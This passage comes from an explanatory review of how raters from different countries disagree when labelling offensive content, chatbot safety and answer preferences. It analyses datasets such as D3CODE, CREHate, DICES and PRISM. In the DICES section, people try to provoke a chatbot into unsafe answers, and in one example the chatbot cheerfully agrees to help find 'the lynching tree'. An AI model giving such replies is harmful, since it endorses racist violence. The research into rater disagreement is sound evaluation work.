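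The researchers also split each person's care score into the average for their country and the person's distance from it. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimate for the country average was larger, at 0.27, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.087). For purity, both estimates were 0.05, and again only the individual one was significant.

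Davani and colleagues conclude that labels depend mainly on individuals' moral values rather than their countries' norms. The evidence for an individual effect is good, but the evidence against a country effect is much weaker, because it rests on only 21 country averages, and a comparison that small can easily miss a real effect. It seems safe to say that a developer can predict little about how someone will rate a comment from knowing that they are Brazilian, even though Brazil's average is among the highest.

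### Hate speech within one language

Annotators from different countries disagree even when they share a language. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built the CREHate dataset from 1,580 English posts. They recruited 1,061 people from Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. Each post received hate or non-hate labels from five people per country, and the majority decided that country's label.

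All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four out of five agreed on another 25.5%. On average, two countries gave the same label 78.8% of the time. Agreement was highest between Australia and the UK, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often any two small groups would agree. Lee and colleagues therefore ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, and compared their majorities. They repeated this 100,000 times and found average agreement of about 81%. Two countries disagreed on about 21% of posts and two random groups on about 19%, so most of the disagreement would have appeared without sorting anyone by country. The gap between Singapore and South Africa, however, was far outside the range that random grouping produced.

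Some of the disagreement arose because some countries judged posts more harshly than others. The team used McNemar's test to check whether, when two countries disagreed on a post, one was usually the harsher. The imbalance was significant in eight of the ten pairs. Shifting the threshold might correct for this, but the test does not measure how much disagreement would remain.

Lee and colleagues chose posts likely to be hateful, and many likely to divide people. They took 980 from a largely American dataset, with about two hateful posts for each harmless one. They found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube for groups and words that local people associated with hate. Two local raters judged these 600 in advance, and the team kept equal numbers that neither, one or both had called hateful, so a third of them had already split two people from the same country. The 56.2% figure is therefore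 a poor guide to how often countries would agree on ordinary posts.

Some disagreement came from misunderstanding. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, with sarcasm the most common single cause. If a Singaporean misses a British joke, their label is not evidence of Singaporean norms. Agreement between countries was also lower on the local posts (76.2%) than on the mostly American ones (80.5%). Misunderstanding fits this pattern, but the local posts also contained more divisive topics.

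Lee and colleagues told people to consider how others of their nationality would see each post. The labels therefore reflect what people believe about their compatriots' norms, and those beliefs may be more uniform than the norms themselves.

Singapore's result is especially uncertain because of how participants were recruited. All the Singaporeans came from one platform, Tictag, all the Americans from Mechanical Turk, and everyone else from Prolific. Only 3% of the Americans were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans and 73% of the South Africans. Lee and colleagues report that people from culturally distant countries agreed less, with a correlation of −0.66 between distance and agreement across the ten pairs of countries. But the four most distant pairs all include Singapore, so anything unusual about the Singaporean group could have produced the pattern.

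### Volunteers from 87 countries

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reached more countries by recruiting volunteers, who took part to see how their answers compared with those of other people and AI systems. The volunteers judged 300 descriptions of everyday behaviour and 300 examples of possible hate speech, all selected from existing datasets based on signs that people might disagree about them.

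They then correlated each group's average answers with the original labels. A correlation does not change when a group adds the same amount to every score, so it reflects differences in how groups order the items but not in how harshly they score them overall. For everyday behaviour, the correlation was 0.76 among people from English-speaking countries, 0.75 in the Confucian zone and 0.73 in the Baltic countries, but only 0.45 in Latin America. For hate speech, it was 0.70 in English-speaking countries and between 0.32 and 0.47 everywhere else.

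Unequal numbers of labels probably exaggerate the gap between zones on hate speech. English-speaking countries supplied 4,025 labels, or about 13 per example, while the other zones supplied between 54 and 387 each, or at most slightly more than one per example. Averages of one or two people's answers are noisy, and noise lowers correlations, so some of the gap would appear even if every zone had identical norms. The Confucian zone's correlation of 0.75 on everyday behaviour may likewise understate its agreement with the original labels, since it came from fewer than two labels per item.

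Some of the disagreements were mild. On average, Christians called "Going to church to practice your religion" good, while Buddhists and people with no religion called it okay.

### Chatbot conversations and images

Rating a chatbot's reply is closer to what post-training raters do than rating a stranger's comment is. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released two sets of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the larger set, DICES-990, they recruited 173 people in the US and India to judge the chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics.

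The attempts at provocation make these conversations more contentious than ordinary ones, but some are tame. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an example in which a user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they needn't talk to it if they don't want to.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same conversations, found that American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. The average distance between two people's answers was 0.030 among Americans and 0.064 among Indians, where 0 means identical answers. But the Indian raters came from two recruitment pools, with average distances of 0.045 and 0.082, so the gap between the pools was about as large as the gap between the countries. The pool with the higher average distance included only 12 Indians.

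These distances measure how consistent each country's raters were, not whether Indian raters called more replies unsafe or objected to different ones. Across both countries, about a quarter of the conversations received nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes.

Raters also changed their own answers over time. Of the 19 who took part in two rounds four months apart, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. With 25 questions on each of 990 conversations, that person had at most 24,750 answers to compare, so at least one in eight changed. Researchers who compare two countries without accounting for this will mistake some ordinary inconsistency for cultural difference.

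Raters within a single country also disagree about safety. In one conversation from the smaller set in *DICES Dataset*, which used only US raters, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe. Its wider analysis combines both DICES sets and finds that ethnicity matters more in combination with gender and age than alone. That analysis has no separate term for country, so it cannot show how much difference living in India or the US makes.

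Saakyan and colleagues describe DIVE, a dataset in which 636 raters judged the safety of about 1,000 images that AI models had generated from text prompts. Each image received about 32 ratings. The images were not chosen to provoke cultural disagreement, which makes DIVE a useful contrast to D3CODE and CREHate.

DIVE is less useful for comparing countries directly. Its raters came from more than ten countries by birth or nationality, but all of them lived in the UK or the US. DIVE also analyses disagreement by demographic group, not by country, so it gives no figure for national agreement to compare with CREHate's. Saakyan and colleagues looked for cultural effects when they reanalysed these datasets.

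### Ranking kinds of harm

The clearest evidence on how people rank harmful content by severity comes from *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the US and Vietnam. The survey, translated into each country's main language, covered 66 types of harmful content, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. Each participant saw half of them.

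For each type, people stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers to run from the same minimum to the same maximum. Someone whose fines ranged from $1 to $10 could receive the same scores as someone whose fines ranged from $1,000 to $10,000. This removes differences in currency and wealth and most of the difference in harshness, leaving mainly the order in which each person ranked the types.

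No two countries produced the same ranking, but the rankings were similar, with correlations ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. The correlation between the US and Brazil was 0.88. Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list. Posts that harmed children and other vulnerable people generally ranked high, and clickbait came last or second to last in every country.

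Rankings in the middle of the list varied much more. This table gives the median rank of several categories in four of the countries, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Category | US | Brazil | Egypt | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups | 5.5 | 9 | 18.5 | 18 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs and guns | 42 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 23 |
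| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 |

Americans ranked violence as much more serious than sexual content, and Egyptians did the reverse. A platform that used American rankings to decide what to remove first could not satisfy Egyptian users by becoming stricter overall, because to remove more sexual content it would also have to remove violent posts that Egyptians consider less serious.

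Part of the pattern comes from the ranking method. An item at either end of a list has less room to move than one in the middle. Neighbouring items also had similar scores, differing by about 3% on average in the US, and only about 100 people per country rated each type, so chance could easily move an item several places. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps like the 43 places between the countries that ranked marijuana sales highest and lowest.

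Jiang and colleagues took the 66 types from platforms' published rules, and Facebook's covered every one. Because they did not choose types for being contentious, the survey avoids the inflated disagreement of CREHate. But it is limited to harms that American companies had already recognised, so it cannot detect anything that people in Indonesia might worry about but those rules never mention. The researchers acknowledge this, and warn against explaining the results with national stereotypes because they did not study people's reasons.

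### English text and online raters

Most of these studies used English text, and all of them recruited people who were already online. Davani and colleagues required participants to have a high level of English. In Egypt or Brazil, people who meet that requirement are likely to have had more schooling and more contact with foreign media than most people there. Sampling this way may make countries look more alike than they are.

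Age can have the opposite effect. In D3CODE, 74% of the Ghanaian raters were 30 or younger, compared with 13% of the Japanese, so comparing Ghana with Japan partly means comparing young adults with older ones. The differences between regions remained when the team controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

Weak English does not seem to have led many of D3CODE's raters to report confusion. Raters chose the option to say they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, but only about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Native speakers may have noticed more often that a comment lacked context, or other raters may have been less willing to admit confusion in a paid task. If they were less willing, some of their ratings would be guesses.

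Davani and colleagues defend their choice of English on the grounds that developers commonly recruit people around the world to label English text, a practice the study was meant to imitate. D3CODE is therefore good evidence that a different rater pool would have produced different labels, but weaker evidence about what Egyptians in general find offensive, especially in Arabic.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual AI benchmark that starts from local languages, has raters judge each response once for safety and again for cultural appropriateness. A secular message to a devout mourner could be rated safe but culturally inappropriate, and a single offensiveness score would not show the difference. The Indian raters worked in separate Hindi, Tamil and Indian English groups, but each group had only four people, so one person's taste could easily be mistaken for the group's norm.

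## Telling cultural difference apart from other causes of disagreement

Two countries' labels can differ for reasons other than culture. One country's raters may be younger, more careless or more reluctant to use the ends of a scale, or they may have read a translation that changed the question. Before calling a gap cultural, an analyst has to rule out these causes, or at least estimate how much of the gap they could explain.

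### One gap with several explanations

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to tell cultural difference apart from other causes of disagreement. It compares 200 people in mainland China with 200 people, most of them in Europe, who had answered in English for an earlier study. Each person watched one of four videos and rated how empathetic the machine in it seemed, using ten statements scored from 0 to 100. The two groups gave similar ratings to two companions designed to express empathy. But the Chinese group gave much higher ratings to two plain apps, with medians up to 52 points apart on emotional responsiveness.

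The translation was one possible cause of the disagreement. The team had asked several people to translate the statements into Chinese and others to translate the result back into English. This revealed that "The system seemed emotionally intelligent" had turned into a statement about conveying intelligence through emotion, and a second panel reworded it. The team then tested for measurement invariance, which means that a scale works the same way in both groups. The same statements should group together in both languages, each should track the underlying impression equally strongly, and people with the same impression should give the same average rating. The Chinese version met all three requirements, although one measure of fit fell slightly outside its recommended range.

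Schmidmaier and colleagues also argue that a general translation fault would have shifted the ratings of all four videos, not just those for the two apps. This is a good argument against a fault in the questionnaire, but a weaker one against a fault in the videos, because the team translated each soundtrack separately and re-recorded it with synthetic voices.

Three explanations for the gap remained. First, earlier research had found that Chinese respondents choose the extreme rejecting end of a scale less often than British ones, but do not differ at the affirming end. That habit would raise Chinese ratings of the apps without changing those of the companions. Second, different firms recruited the two groups, because the platform used for the English sample had too few members in mainland China. Third, Chinese viewers may really interpret a lack of empathy differently. The data cannot separate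 these explanations, so the team treats the gap as an upper bound on the cultural difference. That holds only if the other causes widened the gap, and they could instead have hidden part of the cultural difference.

### Habits of using a scale

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a particular way, whatever the question. Some people favour the ends, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey questions about family and gender roles, notes that the tendency to agree is more common among older and less educated people. It also cites a comparison that found more of this tendency in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

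Differences in response style can produce international findings that weaken once researchers correct for them. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a 45-country study which had found that people's experiences of love grew more intense with economic development up to a point, then less intense. They allowed countries to differ in how wide a range of feeling each answer covers. Where people avoid extremes, for instance, a 6 out of 9 may express a feeling that people elsewhere would score as 8. With this correction, the estimate for the curve shrank from −0.06 to −0.04, and its range of uncertainty included zero. The curve may still exist, but the data no longer provide good evidence for it. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several corrections, because it is rarely clear which one suits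 a dataset best.

Simpler checks need only a spreadsheet. For *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), researchers calculated each person's average over 36 ratings and the share of those ratings at either end of the scale, and then compared the groups. They also rescaled every rating by subtracting the person's own average and dividing by the person's own standard deviation:

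$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{person's average}}{\text{person's standard deviation}}$$

This rescaling, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' survey of harmful content, preserves differences in how people rank items but removes differences in how harshly they rate them, including real ones. If Egyptians really do find more comments offensive than Japanese people do, rescaling will hide it. It makes sense to report the results with and without rescaling.

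Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of extreme answers, but people who tend to agree will still say yes too often. Response styles can also mislead the invariance tests described above. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, added these styles to simulated survey data and found that they substantially worsened the tests' results. A scale may therefore fail the tests even though it means the same thing in both countries, because people use it differently.

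### Separating raters, items and cultural zones

Most studies record their raters' age and gender, and many record ethnicity, so an analyst can include these in a statistical model. Saakyan and colleagues did this for the eight safety datasets their audit found. They grouped raters by the cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which are finer than the quadrants and include Catholic Europe and the Confucian zone. Zones don't always follow geography, and the Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone.

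They started with a model that ignores people's backgrounds. For ratings on a scale, it is

$$y_{rj} = \beta_0 + u_r + v_j + \varepsilon_{rj}$$

Here *y* is the rating that rater *r* gives item *j*, and β₀ is the overall average. The term *u* is how much harsher than average this rater is, *v* is how much worse than average this item is, and ε is whatever remains. For yes-or-no labels, a similar sum predicts the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of a score.

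Models of this kind, called multilevel models, help prevent a few strict raters from making a whole country look strict. If someone in D3CODE, the 21-country study, rates 40 comments harshly, that is mostly evidence about that one person. Without the term *u*, the analysis would treat those ratings as 40 separate opinions.

The fuller model adds the rater's background:

$$y_{rj} = \beta_0 + \beta_D^\top D_r + \beta_C^\top C_r + u_r + v_j + \varepsilon_{rj}$$

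*D* is the rater's age group, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and *C* is the rater's cultural zone. The zone coefficients estimate how much more harshly people in one zone rate than people in another with the same recorded demographics. Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with demographics alone, then with zone added, and compared how well the two versions explained the ratings.

Extra coefficients nearly always improve the fit a little, so the comparison has to penalize them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common measure, is twice the number of coefficients minus twice the log-likelihood, which measures fit. Lower values are better. PRISM is a collection of conversations that people around the world held with chatbots and then rated. On this data, adding zones to the model without demographics took seven more coefficients and raised the log-likelihood by about 10.6.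 The AIC therefore fell by 7.3, which is the 21.3 gained from better fit minus a penalty of 14 for the extra coefficients. If zones made no difference, an improvement in fit this large would occur about three times in a thousand.

The table shows what zone added to a model that already included demographics. Rater variance is the spread of *u*, or how much raters differ in general harshness.

| Dataset | Material | Did zone significantly improve the model? | Change in rater variance |
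|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Online comments | Yes | −4.8% |
| CREHate | English posts | Yes | −1.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' survey | Types of harmful content | Yes | −3.2% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot replies | Yes | −6.5% |
| PRISM | Raters' own chatbot conversations | Yes | −1.1% |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images, rated for stereotypes | Yes | −18.5% |
| DIVE | AI-generated images, rated for safety | No | +0.3% |
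| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | No | −2.1% |

### A detectable but small effect

Adding zone improved the model in six of the eight datasets, so differences in age, gender and recorded ethnicity do not fully explain why ratings differ between zones. NLPositionality was a poor test because nearly all its raters came from one zone.

Two of the six studies are also weaker evidence than they look. In CulturalFrames, each country's raters judged their own set of images, and in PRISM, raters judged their own conversations, so a gap between zones could come from the material being judged. People from different zones judged the same material in D3CODE, CREHate, DICES-990 and the survey by Jiang and colleagues, and these four results are still good evidence of a real difference.

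Accounting for zone reduced the variance between raters by 4.6% on average. This lowers the standard deviation by about 2.3%, so if raters' harshness typically varied by one point around the average, it would vary by about 0.98 points after allowing for zone. Much of this small effect comes from CulturalFrames, and the average reduction in variance for the other seven datasets is 2.7%. Most of the difference in harshness between raters is therefore not explained by zone or by anything else in the model.

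An effect this small makes zone a poor guide to how one person will label a comment, but it can still matter to a developer because it can shift the average of a large pool drawn from one zone. Raters' personal quirks tend to cancel out as the pool grows, while a tendency shared across the zone remains however many people the developer recruits there.

The 4.6% also leaves out any effect of culture on how people rank items. It measures only differences in overall harshness, because the formula assumes that belonging to a zone moves all of a rater's scores up or down by the same amount. If people in one zone were harsher about jokes on saints but more lenient about swearing, their average might match everyone else's, and the model would show no effect of zone.

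Overlap between background characteristics also makes cultural differences harder to isolate. In DIVE, zone clearly improved the model when added alone (p = 0.003), but not when demographics were already included (p = 0.58). Ethnicity and birthplace are closely linked, so a cultural difference can appear in the model as an ethnic one, or the reverse. D3CODE did not record ethnicity, so its estimate for zone may include some ethnic differences. In CREHate, zone became significant only after demographics were included, perhaps because differences in the countries' mix of raters had masked its effect.

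The formula also has no separate term for countries within a zone, so a single unusual country can make its whole zone look different. This is a concern for D3CODE because its Chinese raters were such outliers.

Adjusting for age in this way assumes that age has the same effect everywhere. When Saakyan and colleagues let the effects of age, gender and ethnicity vary by place, the model improved only for D3CODE. But D3CODE is the largest of the datasets and the only one with age and gender balanced within every zone, so similar differences in the others may have gone undetected.

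### Finding culturally sensitive items

Averages cannot show which comments or images divide people, so the same team also developed a test for individual items. They went back to grouping raters by the four cultural quadrants, which put more raters in each group. They defined an item as culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe while the majorities in the others would call it safe. If developers left that quadrant out of the rater pool, the item would probably be labelled "safe".

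Suppose *n* raters from a quadrant judge an item and *k* of them call it unsafe. The test estimates θ, the share of the whole quadrant that would call it unsafe. It starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the votes, which gives a Beta distribution. *H* is the resulting probability that a majority of the quadrant would call the item unsafe:

$$H_q = P(\theta_q > 0.5), \qquad \theta_q \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_q,\; 1 + n_q - k_q)$$

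The score for quadrant *q* multiplies this by the probability that each of the other quadrants would call the item safe:

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

An item counts as culturally sensitive if this score is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

None of the eight raters in quadrant I called the comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but all five in quadrant IV did. The probability that a majority would call it harmful is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, in quadrant I and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984, in quadrant IV. The score is therefore 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. A developer who pooled the 13 votes would label the comment "safe", by eight votes to five.

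The test needs at least three raters per quadrant. If all three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of the three in another do, the score is 0.9375 × 0.9375, or 0.88. If only two of the three in the first quadrant call it unsafe, the score is still 0.64, which is enough to pass.

With groups this small, an item can pass by chance alone. If two quadrants had identical opinions, each split evenly over an item, and three raters came from each, the item would pass 14 times in 64, or 22% of the time. If only a fifth of people in both quadrants would call it unsafe, it would still pass about 11% of the time. Recruiting more raters would fix the problem in the second case but not when opinion is evenly split, because a sample of any size could then produce a majority either way.

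These cases are invented, and many real items had more raters, or had a third or fourth quadrant whose raters also had to call them safe. The best check would be to shuffle raters among the quadrants at random and count how many items still pass, much as Lee and colleagues did with nationality in CREHate. Saakyan and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so it is unclear how many of their culturally sensitive items are due to chance.

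| Dataset | Items scoring above 0.5 | Items scoring above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3CODE | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues' survey | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Average | 10.5% | 3.4% |

The averages give each dataset equal weight, although NLPositionality's figure is based on only one item out of nine. The divisive material in D3CODE and CREHate cannot fully explain these rates, because DIVE did not select for disagreement and has the highest rate. But DIVE is also the dataset where zone added nothing beyond demographics. The test excludes a quadrant only if all its raters share a gender, age group or ethnicity, and it drops the ethnicity condition for some datasets. Some of DIVE's culturally sensitive images may therefore divide ethnic groups or generations rather than zones.

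The method also leans towards "unsafe", because missing harmful content can have serious consequences. On a graded scale, any rating above the lowest point counts as unsafe, so a D3CODE rater who found a comment very slightly offensive is counted as rating it unsafe. A rater who merely avoids the ends of scales would be counted the same way. Under this rule, every type of content in the survey by Jiang and colleagues would have counted as unsafe, so the team raised the cut-off for that dataset to "very upsetting".

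Some items probably count as culturally sensitive only because one group of raters is harsher overall. In DICES-990, Indian raters alone objected in 107 of the 130 culturally sensitive conversations. The test also estimated that 23% of all the conversations would strike most Indian raters as unsafe, compared with 13% for most American raters. A stricter group will often be the only one to object to borderline material, and a lower filter threshold may be enough to handle such items.

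The way raters were recruited may account for other disagreements. In CREHate, quadrant II alone objected to 92 of the 174 sensitive posts. That quadrant is evidently Singapore, whose raters were all recruited through a different platform from everyone else.

The 10% figure overstates the share of items that a typical Western rater pool would miss. Across the six datasets, 209 of the 915 culturally sensitive items would be called unsafe only by quadrant I. One comment congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality, and 11 of 15 raters from quadrant I called it harmful, compared with one of five from quadrant II. A pool of British, American and Australian raters would have caught that comment. Such a pool would miss roughly the other three-quarters of the culturally sensitive items, minus any that were classed as culturally sensitive by chance.

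### Careless and unstable judgements

Developers have several ways to catch raters who aren't paying attention. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes questionnaires with hidden attention checks and pairs of questions worded in opposite directions. Raters whose answers to a pair contradict each other have to retake the questionnaire.

Rating times can also help show whether disagreement comes from careless clicking. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), in which people rated models' answers to Arabic prompts, found no implausibly fast ratings. Of the 50 answers that raters disagreed about most, fourteen concerned politics, geopolitics or sect, ten religion, nine family, nine prohibited conduct and vice, and five gender roles and modesty. Random clicking would not concentrate disagreement on these subjects unless they already made up most of the prompts.

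Disagreement within a country is common even among people chosen for their local knowledge. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country rated test items for cultural sensitivity on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average agreement was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each had worked for a different developer, the two developers might have formed quite different ideas of the same country's norms.

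Even attentive raters may lack a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot because the task demands one. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The two wordings may not have seemed equivalent to everyone, since the second averaged about 15 points lower across all raters.

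In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. So if one country's pool had more inconsistent raters, its labels might look more permissive even if its norms were the same as other countries'.

The result depends on an unusual definition of inconsistency. For this part of the study, the researchers divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. They did not use repeated questions. Someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt about child safety and 95 to a severe one can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who gives 100 to both looks steady. The definition alone could make steady raters appear harsher. Filtering by this measure may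 remove people who draw finer distinctions or hold more permissive norms, along with those who answered at random.

The flipped labels also come from simulations that drew only five raters per prompt. According to an appendix, 17 labels flipped, compared with using all raters, when the five were drawn only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Since some labels changed with either half, part of the effect may come from which five raters happened to be drawn.

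Age, gender, education, income and politics barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers cannot screen for inconsistency by asking for these details. The predictors listed for PluriHarms did not include country. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items for each rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeated items would show how much of a gap between countries could come from raters changing their minds.

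Giving raters the same items twice won't reveal that they understand the question differently. If "harmful" suggests physical danger to most people in one country and indecency to most in another, raters in both may repeat their answers a month later while still labelling different things. Detecting this requires interviewing raters about what they think the word means, or testing for measurement invariance. A developer who mistakes a difference in interpretation for a difference in values might build two versions of a model when clearer instructions would have been enough.

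### Country as a stand-in for culture

Even if a gap between countries remains after all these checks, culture may not be the cause. Countries also differ in their laws, wealth and news coverage, and in who signs up for online rating work.

In Europe at least, country seems to carry information that education, income, religion and other social characteristics do not. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey, which had asked 50,116 people in 30 countries about their values and opinions. They measured how closely each person's answers matched those of ten language models, then reweighted the data so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 social characteristics. The differences between the country averages hardly shrank. For one model, Claude Opus 4.6, their standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

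Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation between individuals, depending on the model. These figures are not comparable with the 2.9% that Davani and colleagues found for countries in D3CODE. Wightman and colleagues averaged each person's answers over dozens of questions, which removes much of the noise in any single rating, and they measured closeness to a model instead of offence.

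For most of the models, country explained much less when the researchers used only 21 questions about basic values, such as how closely respondents resembled a person who held a certain value. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions may partly reflect a country's political climate and media. The same could be true of safety labels. Labellers in two countries may disagree about a joke about a politician because the scandal behind it made the news in only one of them. A developer could learn little from that disagreement about either country's norms on mockery.

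Political scientists and psychologists disagree about how much nations matter to culture. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argue that nations are powerful cultural units. The safety datasets also show much more variation within zones than between them, but the differences between zones can still be reliable.

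The maps that group countries are uncertain too. Alemán and Woods (2016) warn that the World Values Survey's value measures do not support meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, a country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map is least reliable for many of the places that rater pools leave out. The result can also depend on the choice of grouping. In PRISM, adding zone improved the model after the team had allowed for demographics, but adding quadrant did not (p = 0.94).

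Asking for raters' country of birth, rather than their nationality or residence, helps a little. All of DIVE's raters lived in the UK or the US, yet grouping them into zones by birthplace improved the model that left out demographics, while grouping them by nationality made it worse than having no zones. In PRISM, birthplace did slightly better than residence. In NLPositionality, neither the country where people had lived longest nor their current country helped.

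A more direct approach is to ask raters about their own values, as the D3CODE team did. Saakyan and colleagues point out that collecting this information is expensive and hard at scale. A short questionnaire may still be worth the cost for subjects such as bereavement, because whether a rater prays is probably a better predictor than nationality of how they would judge a secular condolence.

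## Measuring disagreement over what makes an answer helpful

Most requests to a chatbot carry little risk of offence. When someone asks for a wedding toast or advice about talking to their mother, raters have to decide which of several harmless answers is best. People in two countries could agree on every safety label and still disagree about these preference labels. The largest comparison so far found wide differences of taste within each country, but little difference between countries on the values it measured.

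### A survey in five countries

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race. The survey is therefore better evidence about national populations than a survey of crowdworkers would be.

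The team, mostly at Meta, chose 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny toast to a groom the user once dated. Meta's model Llama 3.3 drafted answers reflecting different values. For each prompt, the researchers picked one answer from each end of a value axis and a third that balanced the two. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. For the rest, they used axes for individualism or gender roles. The map's axes had divided people most in a smaller exploratory study, where people could also write their own ideal answers.

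Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language, and Indian participants could choose Hindi or English. Each prompt appeared above the three selected answers and a default answer, which Llama wrote without being asked for particular values. Participants chose the answer they liked best.

The researchers scored each choice as 1 for a secular or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, the averages clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each cultural quadrant. The five distributions looked much alike, so knowing whether someone is Brazilian or French does little to help predict which values they prefer in an everyday answer.

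Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts were too ordinary to bring out national differences. Inglehart and Welzel built their map from questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, which are rarely relevant to a request for productivity tips. Countries might still differ over how to answer someone who is bereaved. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a user "struggling with a loss" to illustrate how spiritual and secular tastes can conflict.

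Chance probably accounts for some of the spread within countries. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, and Americans chose the default 61% of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between the two axes, a typical American's position on each axis is based on about three choices. Someone choosing at random among the three labelled answers would land within a sixth of one end of the axis about 30% of the time. Nationality predicts these scores poorly partly because a few noisy choices are hard to predict from any variable.

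Countries differed in how often people chose the default. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random clicking would give 25%. These gaps are too large to be chance in a survey of this size, but they have several possible explanations. Americans may share more of the default's values or be more used to its style. Translation may have made the default less appealing elsewhere, or more Indian participants may have clicked without reading.

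Nationality also matters more in general opinion surveys. In the European data that Wightman and colleagues analysed, Swedes' opinions were closest to those of language models and Bulgarians' were furthest. This gap was larger than the gap between groups on any single social characteristic. But the respondents were answering questions about values and politics, not choosing between chatbot replies.

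### The models' answers

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, 20 times each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify whether each answer was more secular, or more oriented to self-expression, than the balanced answer people had seen. On the answers the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 80–84% of the time for the traditional-secular axis and 88–91% for the self-expression axis, depending on the language.

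In English, nearly every model's answers fell in quadrant I, which represents secular and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less consistently. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. When asked to write an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. Differences as mild as these can count as differences in values on these axes.

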